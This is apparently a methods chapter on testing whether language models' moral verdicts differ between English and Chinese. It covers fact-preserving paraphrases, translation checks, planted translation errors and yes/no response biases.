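Famous dilemmas are also a problem because a model may repeat a familiar verdict without responding to the details. The trolley problem is one of the most discussed dilemmas in philosophy, and the Moral Machine results appeared in 2018. Jin and colleagues argue that their models cannot have seen MultiTP in training, because they generated the vignettes for the study, but that is true only of the exact sentences. Training data probably contains far more discussion of trolleys in English than in Swahili, so a gap between the languages could partly reflect memorised verdicts.

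One way to check is to compare published scenarios with new ones of the same kind. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) did this in English in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, using the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements about sacrificing some people's interests for the greater good. GPT-4 wrote 110 more statements, and 90 remained after three experts in utilitarianism scored and criticised them. Nine models answered both sets on a scale from 1 to 7. Marraffini and colleagues conclude that no average differed by more than one point between the old and new statements, and their tests support this in 17 of 18 comparisons. But one point is a generous margin, because on causing harm for a greater good, Llama 3 70B scored 2.0 and the human sample 3.3, so a shift almost as large as that gap could have counted as no difference.

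### Clear cases and contested ones

Before running any model, Huang and colleagues sorted their 105 scenarios into 33 violations, 26 acceptable acts and 46 contested cases, using the published ratings and, for the new stories, their own design. The clear cases help reveal errors in the test. If a model calls stealing from a charity box wrong in every English reply but in only 80% of Chinese ones, a mistranslation or a misread reply is a more likely explanation than the model tolerating theft, and the evaluator should find the fault before interpreting any other results.

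Clear cases reveal little about values, because the model's verdict can't vary much. Khandelwal and colleagues found that all their models, in every language, leaned the same way on two of the nine dilemmas, whereas verdicts on the students' occupation varied considerably. Adding clear cases to a test also shrinks the overall gap between languages. Suppose a test has the same proportions as Huang and colleagues' set, and the model condemns every violation and excuses every acceptable act in both languages. A ten-point overall gap then means a gap of about 23 points on the contested cases. Two evaluators could report very different language effects for the same model just because one included more clear cases, so they should report results separately for each group of cases.

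Verdicts on contested scenarios are more sensitive to differences in values, but also to translation, wording and run-to-run noise. A scenario that the model condemns half the time has a run variance of 0.25, about five times that of one it condemns 95% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewriting changed verdicts most often on dilemmas where the model had already given different verdicts on identical prompts. Extra translations and runs should therefore go to the contested scenarios first.

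The division of labour is less neat than this suggests. Huang and colleagues measured how closely scenario scores correlated when the same model answered in two languages, and when two models answered in the same language:

| Group | Scenarios | Same model, two languages | Two models, same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 33 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Contested | 46 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Acceptable | 26 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

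Violations did not distinguish the models, as expected when every model condemns them. But acceptable acts distinguished the models at least as well as contested ones did, perhaps because models differ in how readily they find fault with harmless behaviour. An evaluator who cut the acceptable acts to save money would therefore lose a way to tell models apart as well as a warning of problems.

MoralChoice, which Nino Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023, already divided its scenarios into low and high ambiguity, and CMoralEval makes a similar distinction. In a multilingual test, a case that is clear to speakers of one language may not be clear to speakers of another. Huang and colleagues applied ratings of English texts to all six languages. It is safer to have a few native speakers of each language rate the scenarios, and to use as alarms only those that are clear in every language.

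The model's own verdicts are a poor basis for sorting the scenarios. If the evaluator keeps those on which a few English runs split evenly, some will be there by chance. The model will then look more decisive in Chinese only because the evaluator selected on the English runs and not the Chinese ones.

### Writing variants that keep the facts

To make sure that a wording variant doesn't change the act, the evaluator should list the morally relevant facts before rewriting anything. For most scenarios, these are who acts, what they do or fail to do, what they intend, whether the affected people consent, what harm results and how certain it is, and how many people it affects. For Anna's scenario, the list might be: Anna makes her father, the only person affected, believe something false; she does it to avoid spoiling his birthday; he has not agreed to wait for the news; he hears it a day late;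 and the text mentions no medical consequence.

The original runs: "Anna's father is waiting for a medical test result when the doctor phones with bad news. Because it is his birthday, Anna deceives him about the call until the next day." Here are three attempts to reword it:

| Variant | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reason first | It is her father's birthday, so when the doctor phones with bad news about a medical test result he is waiting for, Anna deceives him about the call until the next day. | Sound |
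| Key verb spelled out | Anna's father is waiting for a medical test result when the doctor phones with bad news. Because it is his birthday, Anna deliberately makes him believe something false about the call until the next day. | Sound |
| Plainer verb | Anna's father is waiting for a medical test result when the doctor phones with bad news. Because it is his birthday, Anna does not tell him about the call until the next day. | Fails |

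The failed variant replaces one word of the original with three others. Each of the sound variants adds more new words than that, so a program that measures similarity of meaning might well score the failed one as closer to the original. But in the failed variant Anna only stays silent and no longer deceives anyone. Translating "deceives" as 隐瞒 makes the same mistake. Spelling out the verb also helps in a multilingual test, because "makes him believe something false" is harder for a translator to soften.

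Raters then check that each variant keeps the facts of the original. They should see one variant at a time, without the original or the model's verdicts, and answer questions taken from the list, such as "Does Anna make her father believe something false?", with "yes", "no" and "the text does not say" as options. Raters who see both texts side by side and are asked only whether they describe the same situation tend to say yes. Including a few deliberately faulty variants shows whether the raters are paying attention.

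Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 of nearly 30,000 rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both reviewers judged that all 100 preserved the core conflict, and 94% passed all five checks. This is reassuring, but a failure rate of about 3% could still produce no failures in a sample of 100, and "the core conflict" is a looser standard than a list of facts. In one of their dilemmas, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. One rewrite replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models' verdicts changed from nobody being at fault to him being at fault. The events were the same, but the narrator now sounded sure of himself, which a reader might reasonably hold against him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rightly treat such additions separately from rewrites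 that should not change the verdict. If a scenario has a narrator, the list of facts should include his attitude to what he did.

MultiTP contains a clearer failure, in which a paraphrase changes the facts of the scenario. In the original opening, a car is about to kill one of two parties. GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases, and the fourth describes the brake failure as "putting either of the two sides at risk". A model that changes its answer when death becomes only a risk is responding to a new fact, so the change should not count as instability.

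Evaluators should take particular care not to turn an act into an omission by accident, as the failed version of Anna's story does. Many people judge harm that somebody causes by acting more severely than equal harm that somebody allows, which is called omission bias. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that most of the language models they tested showed this bias more strongly than people did. If some paraphrases describe an omission instead of an act, an evaluator would mistake the bias for sensitivity to wording, or for an effect of language if the change occurs in only one translation. Omission can be a useful condition to test, but evaluators should label and analyse it separately.

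A preference for inaction can distort results even when the wording is perfect. In the classic trolley problem, acting saves more lives and doing nothing respects the rule against killing, so a model that favours inaction looks like one that follows rules. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used 20 established dilemmas, 19 of them word for word, and recorded which option served the greater good separately from which option required action. If a set includes some dilemmas where acting serves the greater good and others where doing nothing does, an evaluator can tell whether a model favours inaction in Chinese or is stricter about rules in that language.

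### Paraphrasing before or after translation

An evaluator who wants several wordings in English and Chinese can write the variants in English and translate each one, or translate only the original and have someone reword it in Chinese. Translating every variant means that each wording exists in both languages. If one variant puts the reason first, for example, any effect that order has equally in both languages cancels when their verdicts are compared. A translation error in one variant also carries less weight, because each is translated separately. However, two English phrasings may end up as the same Chinese phrase, and there is more to translate. Five wordings of 100 scenarios through three translation pipelines require 1,500 translations per language, compared with 300 if only the originals are translated.

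Rewriting after translation produces more natural Chinese, but every Chinese variant repeats the first translation's mistakes. If that translation said 隐瞒, a careful rewriter who never sees the English will keep it in all five variants, and their agreement will look like robustness. Each language also now has its own set of wordings, so the general effects of wording no longer cancel when the languages are compared. Suppose a style of wording typically shifts the average score by five points in either direction. With five unmatched styles in each language, the standard error in the running example rises from 3.6 points to 4.8.

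Written instructions for each variant recover much of what rewriting after translation loses. English and Chinese writers can both follow instructions such as "State the reason first" or "spell out the key verb" for every scenario, so the variants will match in style, though not sentence for sentence. If the budget allows only one approach, paraphrasing first is safer for a claim about languages, because it keeps the comparison crossed and samples the translation error. Rotating the translation pipelines can keep the cost down. One pipeline translates the first variant of Anna's scenario, another translates the second, and the assignment changes from scenario to scenario so that every pipeline handles every kind of variant. This requires 500 translations per language.

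### How much wording changes verdicts

Jin and colleagues tested their five paraphrases on two models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, in 14 languages. At least four of the five paraphrases led to the same choice in 75.9% of cases. They call this relatively consistent, but with only two options, five coin tosses would meet the same standard 37.5% of the time. Two paraphrases led to different choices about 19% of the time, a figure that is easier to interpret. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.56. Because the models ran at temperature 0, sampling can't explain the disagreements, but the faulty fourth paraphrase may explain some of them. Only the opening line changed, so the test doesn't show how rewording the rest of the vignette would affect the choices.

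Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote whole dilemmas in 11 ways and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, with five possible verdicts. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Additions meant to sway the reader changed 10.8%. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's own vocabulary, changed 24.3%, but these rewrites could also end in a different question ("Am I at fault?"), which may explain part of the effect. Across all the rewrites, 58% of the changes altered whether the narrator was blamed, and the rest were between verdicts that agreed on that point.

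They conclude that the small edits had little effect beyond run-to-run noise, which they put at 4% to 13% depending on the model. This comparison understates the effect of the edits because the two rates measure different things. The noise figure is the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs were not unanimous, while a flip is a single new verdict that differs from the majority of those three. With two possible verdicts, noise alone would produce flips one third to two thirds as often as it breaks unanimity. The noise figure averages 8.3% over the four models, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 3% to 6%, so the observed 7.5% probably includes a real effect. Some of that effect may be legitimate, since removing a sentence can also remove a relevant fact. An evaluator can avoid the mismatch by measuring how often two single runs disagree, both when they use the same text and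 when one of them uses a variant.

Other studies varied the instructions but not the scenario. Marraffini and colleagues found that models' ratings changed significantly with the prompt, so they used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and averaged the results over ten runs of each. They still had to discard 5 of the 30 measurements (15 models on two subscales) because the answers varied too much to be meaningful. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg reported that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and they questioned earlier conclusions about models' morality on that basis.

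There is a serious case that much of this sensitivity is not real. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied six English benchmarks with twelve prompt templates that varied the output instructions. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, much of the measured sensitivity came from rigid scoring rules and not from what the models wrote. A rule that requires a reply to begin with a letter will mark "The answer is B" as a failure, even if the model's answer is unchanged. For multiple-choice questions, the rule compared the probabilities of the listed options and did not use the written reply.

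The argument applies to moral tests wherever a crude rule reads the verdict, and an evaluator should consider it seriously before concluding that punctuation changes a model's moral judgements. But it applies only in part, because those benchmarks have reference answers. A model that knows the answer to a sum will give it however the question is phrased, whereas a contested moral scenario has no settled answer to return to. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main test, the models also had to return their verdict as one of a few fixed categories in a structured format, which leaves little for a scoring rule to misread, and a change in point of view still changed nearly a quarter of the verdicts.

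The two explanations are easy to separate in a pilot if the evaluator keeps the full replies. If a second reader, human or machine, finds the same verdict in replies that the scoring rule counted as different, the rule caused the difference and more wordings won't help. If the second reader also finds that the verdict changed, the next step is to check the fact list, because a variant that alters the act will produce the same pattern.

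## Translating the scenarios and measuring translation error

The list of morally relevant facts used to catch bad paraphrases is also the best thing to give a translator. A translator who receives only the English text has to guess which features matter, and may reasonably decide that natural Chinese matters most. With the list, the translator can see that Anna's father must end up believing something false, so a verb that could also describe saying nothing is wrong, even if it reads well.

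Survey researchers have a standard procedure for translating questionnaires, TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Janet Harkness developed it, and the European Social Survey uses it to produce one questionnaire in dozens of languages. The International Test Commission's guidelines on adapting psychological tests (second edition, 2017) similarly recommend using translators who know the subject and the principles of testing as well as both languages and cultures.

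### From notes to a tested text

Besides the facts, the translator's notes should cover what must stay vague and what to do when the target language requires a detail that English leaves out. Chinese has separate words for an older and a younger sister, so a translator of "her sister" usually has to pick one, and two translators may pick differently. Polish past-tense verbs show whether the speaker is a man or a woman. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had a language model translate about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish. In one post, the narrator asks whether it was wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple. The Polish version uses a coarser verb, and the verb's ending makes the narrator a man, which the quoted English doesn't specify. Skórski lists only the coarseness as a fault, but either change could affect how much a reader blames the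 narrator.

For Anna's scenario, the notes might look like this:

| English | Note to the translator |
|---|---|
| "deceives him about the call" | Anna makes him believe something false. Avoid verbs that also fit silence, such as 隐瞒. Do not add how she does it. |
| "bad news" | Keep this vague. Do not suggest that he is dying or that a delay is dangerous. |
| "Because it is his birthday" | This is her reason. Do not add words that praise or excuse it. |
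| "until the next day" | The deception ends the next day. Do not make it open-ended. |

Two translators then work independently from the notes. If one writes 欺骗 for "deceives" and the other writes 隐瞒, the disagreement shows that the verb needs attention, which might have gone unnoticed with a single translator. A reviewer compares both versions with the notes, and an adjudicator settles any remaining disputes and records the reasons. For the pretest, several Chinese speakers who have not seen the English read the text and retell it in their own words. The translation has failed if they report that Anna "didn't tell him".

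Translators should also report anything odd in the English before they start. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines machine translations of standard benchmarks into European languages. In one science question, the English had "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation kept the error. In another, the Danish translation fixed an awkward English phrase. If some translations fix problems in the English and others keep them, the scenarios will differ between languages for a reason nobody has recorded.

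TRAPD has one drawback for a multilingual benchmark because it merges the translators' versions into one agreed text. A survey needs a single text, but this leaves a benchmark with only one pipeline. The evaluator should therefore treat the team's text as one pipeline and keep at least one or two others separate from it through to the final data. Reviewers should correct a translation only where it fails the fact list, and leave its style alone. If a reviewer changes every version to use the same verb, the translations will vary less than translators really do, and the evaluator will underestimate the translation error.

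Huang and colleagues came closer to this than most. They obtained four machine translations of each story in each language, two from translation services and two from language models, and used two of the four. They divided the evaluative terms for each story, such as "wrong/right" and "oppose/support", into two blocks and paired each block with a different translation, so averaging over the terms also averages over the two translations. They automatically screened the translations for problems with names, length and script, checked a back-translation, and flagged translations unlike those from the other engines. The screen flagged 184 translations in total, and the researchers held out 71 of them after reading them. Native readers reviewed the English, Chinese, German and Japanese materials but not the Korean or French, so readers should place less trust in the results for those two languages.

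Comparing the four engines' renderings can't reveal an error they all share. If three engines wrongly choose 隐瞒 (conceal) and the fourth correctly chooses 欺骗 (deceive), the correct rendering looks like the outlier. Huang and colleagues also don't report how much the choice of rendering changed the scores. They could estimate this from their existing data by testing whether two pairs of evaluative terms agree more closely when they share a rendering than when they don't.

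### Writing the question in each language

The question about the scenario needs different treatment from the scenario itself, because the translator has to make it elicit a moral verdict of the intended strength rather than preserve facts. Thellmann and colleagues report that in the French version of MMLU, a general knowledge test, a translation program turned the answer option "Wrong" into "Faux" ("false"), which changed a moral judgement into a factual one. A model that had answered the English item correctly got the French one wrong.

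A mistake like this affects one verdict in a hundred if it is in a single scenario, but if it is in the question it affects every reply in that language, and adding scenarios doesn't reduce the error. English "wrong" also has no exact Chinese equivalent. 错 (*cuò*) covers both mistakes and misdeeds, while 不道德 (*bú dàodé*, "immoral") is unambiguously moral but harsher. A model might readily answer that Anna's act was 错 but not 不道德.

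Evaluators should therefore write the questions separately in each language, as Huang and colleagues did, even though the general effects of wording no longer cancel out. A shared specification reduces this problem. For example, the evaluator might ask a writer in each language for a question that names the negative term, using a word that expresses an ordinary moral verdict and is weaker than "immoral". Native speakers can then rate how severe each candidate term sounds, so the evaluator can pair terms of similar strength.

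### What the usual checks miss

Methods for checking translations need testing as much as the translations do. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues argue more generally in *Déjà Vu* (2025) that evaluators of multilingual models should borrow from machine translation, where researchers have spent decades developing reporting standards and testing their own measures of quality.

In back-translation, a second translator puts the Chinese text into English and the evaluator compares the result with the original. The evaluator doesn't need to read Chinese, but the method can miss literal translations that change the meaning. Suppose a variant of Anna's scenario reads "Anna keeps her father in the dark until the next day", and a program translates it word for word as 安娜让父亲在黑暗中待到第二天. In Chinese, this means that Anna makes her father stay in an unlit room overnight. An equally literal back-translation would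 match the original English exactly, so the evaluator wouldn't see the error. A good translator would have used the idiom 蒙在鼓里, literally "covered inside a drum", but its back-translation might be strange enough to lead the evaluator to reject a good translation. Back-translation is more useful for catching omissions, wrong names and reversed negatives.

Embedding similarity is quicker still. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The averages of 0.71 and 0.79 that Li and colleagues reported are cosine similarities. Their examples show that the measure handles idiom poorly. "Frenemy" and its apt Chinese equivalent 塑料姐妹 ("plastic sisters") score only 0.433, although the longer passages that contain them score 0.715. Li and colleagues correctly conclude that a low score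 need not mean a bad translation.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good translation either, and even a careful reader can accept a flawed one. Li and colleagues give another example of a translation they consider acceptable despite its modest score (0.539). It describes a sister-in-law who lives at home while her mother pays many of her bills. In the Chinese version, by their own gloss, she is "around sixty" and "lies-flat", slang for giving up on effort. Neither detail appears in the English passage they quote. These additions make her easier to blame, so the translation would fail a check against a fact list. Li and colleagues had asked the translating models for colloquial text with cultural adaptation where appropriate, which invites such additions.

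Scores from different embedding programs are not comparable either. Skórski's Polish translations averaged 0.89, but he used a different program, so the figure doesn't show that they are better than the Chinese ones. The sensible way to use embeddings is to compare several translations of the same scenario with one program and read the outliers first.

A language model can also review the translations. In *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025) translated 500 questions into five languages with Googletrans, a free software package, and had GPT-5 and Qwen check that random samples kept their meaning. They describe no review by bilingual people. They also translated the replies back into English before another model graded them, so translation could introduce errors twice. All five models averaged between 4.49 and 4.99 out of 5 on the moral questions,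 so either a translation error or a real difference would be hard to detect.

Thellmann and colleagues tested how well such model reviewers find translation errors. Professional translators marked the errors in 225 translated benchmark items, 25 in each of nine languages, and several automatic systems tried to find the same errors. The best, GPT-5.2, found 44% of them, and the other three language models found between 8% and 17%. Each language had only one professional, so we don't know how often two would have agreed, and these figures may understate how well the models did. Even so, if a model reviewer finds no errors in a translation, that is only weak evidence that there are none.

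### Checking the moral content

Comparing ratings of moral content across the two languages comes closer to what the evaluator needs. Li and colleagues had five language models rate, from −2 to 2, how much each of six moral concerns, such as loyalty or fairness, guided the narrator of a dilemma. They took the median of the five ratings in each language. The English and Chinese ratings correlated at 0.89 for the Reddit dilemmas and 0.83 for the Chinese ones, with almost no average difference.

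This is decent evidence that the stories still concerned the same things, but weaker evidence about blame. Anna acts out of care for her father whether she deceives him or merely stays silent, so a translation that softened the verb might leave all six ratings unchanged. The correlation also needs a baseline, because the same five models' ratings might not correlate perfectly even across two readings of the English. All five were among the 13 models whose verdicts the study was testing, so if they interpret Chinese differently from English, the ratings mix that difference with translation error. Having bilingual people answer questions from the fact list would give a cleaner result.

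Skórski's test is larger but has a similar limit. People had already labelled the English posts for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. He trained some classifiers to predict these labels from the English posts and others to predict them from the Polish translations, then measured the chance that a classifier ranks a post with a given label above one without it. That chance was between 0.001 and 0.019 lower for the Polish translations over each of his two collections as a whole, and up to 0.047 lower for individual topics within them.

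The translations evidently preserved most of the information about which concern a post expresses. But a classifier trained on Polish translations can adapt to consistent distortions in them. If the translator made every accusation of betrayal slightly milder, the classifier would learn to recognise the milder wording and remain just as accurate. A language model judging Anna gets no such training and would respond to the milder text as written.

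The losses were largest for authority. Skórski attributes this to real differences in how Polish speakers express authority. I find this hard to accept, because English speakers wrote all the posts, and Polish habits of expression could only enter through the translation. He used one translator and kept the English labels without asking Polish speakers to label the translations, so we can't tell from this study whether he is right. He proposes such relabelling as future work.

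In *Beyond English*, Cheng and Hale (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about Chinese. They found that translating Chinese texts by machine and then applying English tools for detecting moral concerns often lost a substantial amount of cultural information. The two results are compatible. Cheng and Hale's material included scenarios that 202 Chinese people had written to illustrate moral values, and news sentences about official Chinese values such as patriotism and dedication, whereas Skórski started from English posts and used a newer translator. Machine translation may work well enough for short, plain scenarios and still fail on texts full of local references.

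Cheng and Hale had a native speaker translate 90 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes into Chinese, with minor changes for cultural fit, and had two more native speakers review the result. They have published these translations, so an evaluator who uses the vignettes can reuse them with little extra work, after checking that the cultural changes did not alter any facts.

Review by bilingual people is the strongest of these checks, but a reviewer who has just read "deceives" will tend to read deception into 隐瞒. Reviewers, like the raters of wording variants, should therefore answer the factual questions before they see the original. Li and colleagues had two native Chinese speakers with fluent English review a random sample, and both confirmed that the sampled translations preserved the content and the moral framing. But a sample can miss most of the softened verbs, so reviewers should read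 every rendering where the budget allows.

### What happened when the translator changed

Li and colleagues' most informative check was to retranslate the Reddit dilemmas with Google Translate. With the original DeepSeek-R1 translations, models blamed the narrator 5.6 percentage points less often on average when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English. With the new translations, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The 95% interval for this reduction runs from about 0 to 7.4 points.

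Li and colleagues take this as a reason to worry less that the main effect depends on one translation model. The direction of the effect stayed the same, six of eight models were still more lenient in Chinese, and the change was not statistically significant. Their finding about the language of reasoning also held.

But the estimate also fell by more than half when the only intended change was the translator. The upper end of the interval, 7.4 points, is larger than the original effect, so the data do not rule out that the first translation produced all of it. A non-significant change means here that the study could not measure the influence of translation precisely, which is different from showing that it is small. (The reported p-value of 0.19 also fits poorly with an interval that only just reaches zero. Different methods may have produced the two figures.)

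The two pipelines' results differ by 2.9 points, which suggests that translators typically shift the average by about 2 points, compared with the 3 points assumed in the running example. An estimate from two pipelines is extremely rough, but it suggests that the assumption was not absurd. The translations also differed in style, because DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to adapt the text and Google Translate had no instructions. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the tested models, and it may respond differently to prose it wrote itself. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using translators that are not among the tested models.

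Li and colleagues also argue that the effect of translation on moral ratings is far too small to explain the effects they observed. The average difference in ratings between the original and translated dilemmas was less than 0.025 standard deviations (*d*), whereas the observed effects exceeded 1.6. However, the 1.6 measures the difference between models and people rather than between languages. On the Reddit dilemmas, the average model blamed the narrator 39.6% of the time, and the human community did so 53.6% of the time. That 14-point gap is 1.64 times the typical spread between models, which must therefore be about 8.5 points. On the same scale, the language difference of 5.6 points is about 0.65, and the 2.6 points from the second translation are about 0.3.

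Even these smaller figures can't be compared with 0.025, because they are differences in ratings of moral content, while 0.025 is a difference in how often models blame somebody. Nobody knows how many verdicts a small change in the ratings would alter. The average rating difference can also be close to zero when some translations make the narrator look better and others make the narrator look worse. To find out how a translation error affects verdicts, an evaluator has to change a translation and ask for the verdicts again.

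### The round trip

One way to measure translation error is to translate the scenarios from English into Chinese and back, then give the model under test both the original and returned versions in English. The evaluator can reuse the back-translations from the earlier check. Because the model reads and answers in English both times, a difference between its answers to the two versions can't come from the language of the test.

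Suppose that in the running example the model calls the act wrong in 70% of replies to the original English, 66% of replies to the returned English and 60% of replies to the Chinese. It is tempting to conclude that translation accounts for four points of the gap and language for the remaining six. This is right only if the journey back into English changed nothing. The four-point fall combines the effects of both journeys, and the three scores are compatible with very different explanations:

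| Effect of translating back into English | Effect of translating into Chinese | Language effect |
|---|---|---|
| −4 points | 0 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| +3 | −7 | −3 |
| +6 | −10 | 0 |

In each row, the first two numbers add up to −4, the difference between the original and returned English. The last two add up to −10, the difference between English and Chinese. The bottom row describes a translator who restores most of the force that the Chinese lost. A program might do this if 隐瞒 often appeared next to "deceive" in its training data. The literal translation about the father in the dark is an extreme case, because translating it back into English repairs the error completely and the model's English verdict doesn't change.

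Using several back-translators, none of which produced the Chinese text, shows how much the result depends on the choice of back-translator, but not the effects they all share. Blind raters can also apply the fact list to the back-translation. If the Chinese text says Anna only stayed silent but the back-translation describes deception, the error is missing from the back-translation, and the evaluator should exclude that scenario from the calculation.

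The back-translated text is also a paraphrase, and rewording alone changes some verdicts. If 9% of verdicts flip after the round trip and 7% flip after an ordinary English paraphrase that keeps the facts, translation has added little beyond rewording. Without the paraphrase for comparison, the evaluator would attribute the whole 9% to translation. Rewording can also shift the average verdict if the back-translated English is stiffer than the original and stiff prose makes the model harsher or milder.

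Round-trip translation is therefore better for detecting translation error than for correcting for it. A large fall in the score shows that translation changed something and that the scenarios should be checked again. A small fall is less informative, because translating back can undo an error made in the first translation.

### Planting errors of known size

In the other control, the evaluator deliberately adds errors to the translations. Suppose the Chinese translations of 20 scenarios correctly use a strong verb such as 欺骗. The evaluator makes a second copy of each, changes only that verb to a milder one, and runs both copies through the model. The evaluator keeps the altered copies out of the main data.

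If the altered copies lower the average over all 100 scenarios from 60% to 54%, each planted error has lowered the score on its own scenario by an average of 30 points. At that rate, about 33 of the 100 scenarios would need a softened verb to explain the whole ten-point gap between English and Chinese. If reviewers found only two or three, they would have good reason to look for another cause. Li and colleagues' comparison of effect sizes lacked this step, which expresses translation error in the same units as the verdicts.

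The evaluator can also use these errors to test the reviewers, by mixing the altered copies with ordinary translations and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 16 of the 20, or 80%, and also find 8 genuine softened verbs, the best guess is that there were 10 genuine errors and they missed 2. At 30 points each, those two would lower the average by 0.6 points, which the evaluator could reasonably ignore.

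This calculation assumes that genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they are probably harder. Thellmann and colleagues tested some of their automatic reviewers on ordinary machine translations and on translations that each contained one specific error planted by other researchers. Mistral-Large found 42% of the planted errors that changed the meaning, even though it had to mark exactly the right words. On ordinary translations, it matched only 17% of the errors that professionals had marked, under a more lenient rule. The two sets differ in other ways, including the languages they cover, but the gap is large enough to be a concern. If the reviewers in the running example catch 80% of planted errors but only 40% of genuine ones, the 8 genuine errors they found would mean there were 20 in total, and the 12 that remain would lower the score by 3.6 points.

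An evaluator who plants only softened verbs will learn nothing about the effect of added details, such as a sister-in-law's age, or of translations that make an act sound worse. The same softened verb may change the verdict on Anna but not on a scenario about torture, so the planted errors should be spread across clear and contested cases in roughly the same proportions as in the full set.

Testers can also plant the matching error in English by replacing "deceives him about the call" with "keeps the call from him". If this lowers the score on such scenarios by 30 points in English and the corresponding change lowers it by only 5 in Chinese, the English result overstates how much this kind of translation error lowers scores in Chinese. The model may not distinguish the two Chinese verbs, or the verbs may be closer in force than their English counterparts. Having native speakers rate both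 verbs can help show which explanation is right.

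## Asking the question and reading the answer

Once the English and Chinese versions of Anna's story describe the same act, the evaluator usually asks "Was what Anna did wrong?" and counts every "yes" as a judgement that it was. But a "yes" also depends on how readily the model says "yes" to any question, and a "yes" to a negative question may mean the opposite of what the evaluator assumes. Both problems can differ between languages.

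### Asking the question both ways

Let q1 be the share of replies that assert "the act was wrong" when the question names "wrong", and q2 the share that assert the same thing when the question names "right". A "no" to "Was it right?" therefore counts towards q2. The judgement score s is the average of the two shares, and Huang and colleagues pair it with a keying bias b:

s = (q1 + q2)/2 and b = (q1 − q2)/2

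A negative b means that the model prefers "no". The running example might look like this:

| Language | q1 ("Was it wrong?") | q2 ("Was it right?") | s | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

In Chinese, a preference for "no" changes ten replies in a hundred to "no" under each question, which lowers q1 and raises q2. The model would therefore appear ten points harsher in English if the test used only "Was it wrong?", and ten points harsher in Chinese if it used only "Was it right?"

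The average recovers the judgement exactly only if the preference affects both questions equally. Suppose that without the preference the model would condemn an act in 90% of replies, and that the preference turns one "yes" in five into "no". The model then condemns the act in 72% of replies to "Was it wrong?" and 92% of replies to "Was it right?", an average of 82%. If it has this preference only in Chinese, balancing the questions still leaves a false gap of eight points between Chinese and other languages. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that s and b are not pure measures of judgement and bias.

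Answering "no" to both questions is sometimes a coherent judgement rather than a habit. Someone might think that Anna's deception was neither wrong nor right, merely excusable. The preference for "no" in FAR-6 was stronger on acceptable acts than on violations, as this explanation predicts, since it is odd to call harmless behaviour "right". Pairs of terms such as "wrong" and "acceptable" reduce the problem because fewer acts fall between them.

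Huang and colleagues measured three habits under plain questions, the last two with replies in which a letter stands for a full sentence:

| Habit | Average size | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Choosing the option listed second | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Choosing the option that contains the term in the question | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.20 |

Every model showed a preference for "no" in every language. At its average size, this preference would create a 22-point gap between two languages if the evaluator asked "Was it wrong?" in one and "Was it right?" in the other. Listing "wrong" first in one language and second in the other would create a ten-point gap. Using the same question in both languages is safer but not sufficient, because the strength of the "no" preference depended largely on the combination of model and language. For the same reason,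 an evaluator can't correct a Chinese score by subtracting the preference measured in English.

### Habits that a balanced test can hide

Huang had already tested the yes/no question in English. He put 20 dilemmas to ten models in 23 reasoning configurations, collected about 1.35 million replies, and used 18 of the dilemmas for his main results. He asked both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed that action, and he printed "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the rest. This separates a preference for a word from a preference for a position. He then replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, which also reveals any tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes.

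He reports the whole difference between the paired questions, which is twice b. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the difference was −0.91, meaning that average support for a course of action was 91 points lower when "yes" meant support than when "no" did. The words accounted for −0.70 of this and their order for −0.21. When the model answered with letters, it showed almost no preference for affirming the question.

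GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. Its yes/no difference was only −0.08, not clearly different from zero, so it would have passed an ordinary check. But when it answered with letters, it favoured affirming the question by +0.42, regardless of which letter stood for that answer or where the option appeared. Perhaps the model tends to affirm but also tends to avoid the word "yes", and the two tendencies cancel out in a yes/no test. A keying bias near zero therefore doesn't rule out other response biases, and an evaluator who switches to letters still needs both questions.

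Reasoning reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's difference moved 0.70 closer to zero when it reasoned first. But some models did no reasoning when Huang requested a little. Sonnet 5, for example, produced no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of its low-effort calls. Evaluators should record how much a model reasons in each language, because one that reasons in English but answers immediately in Chinese could show different habits in the two languages.

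The habits also have the most effect when the model is undecided. When it firmly supports one course, both questions produce the same verdict and the bias doesn't show. A small b on clear cases is therefore weak evidence that b will be small on contested ones.

### Do models say "no" to everything?

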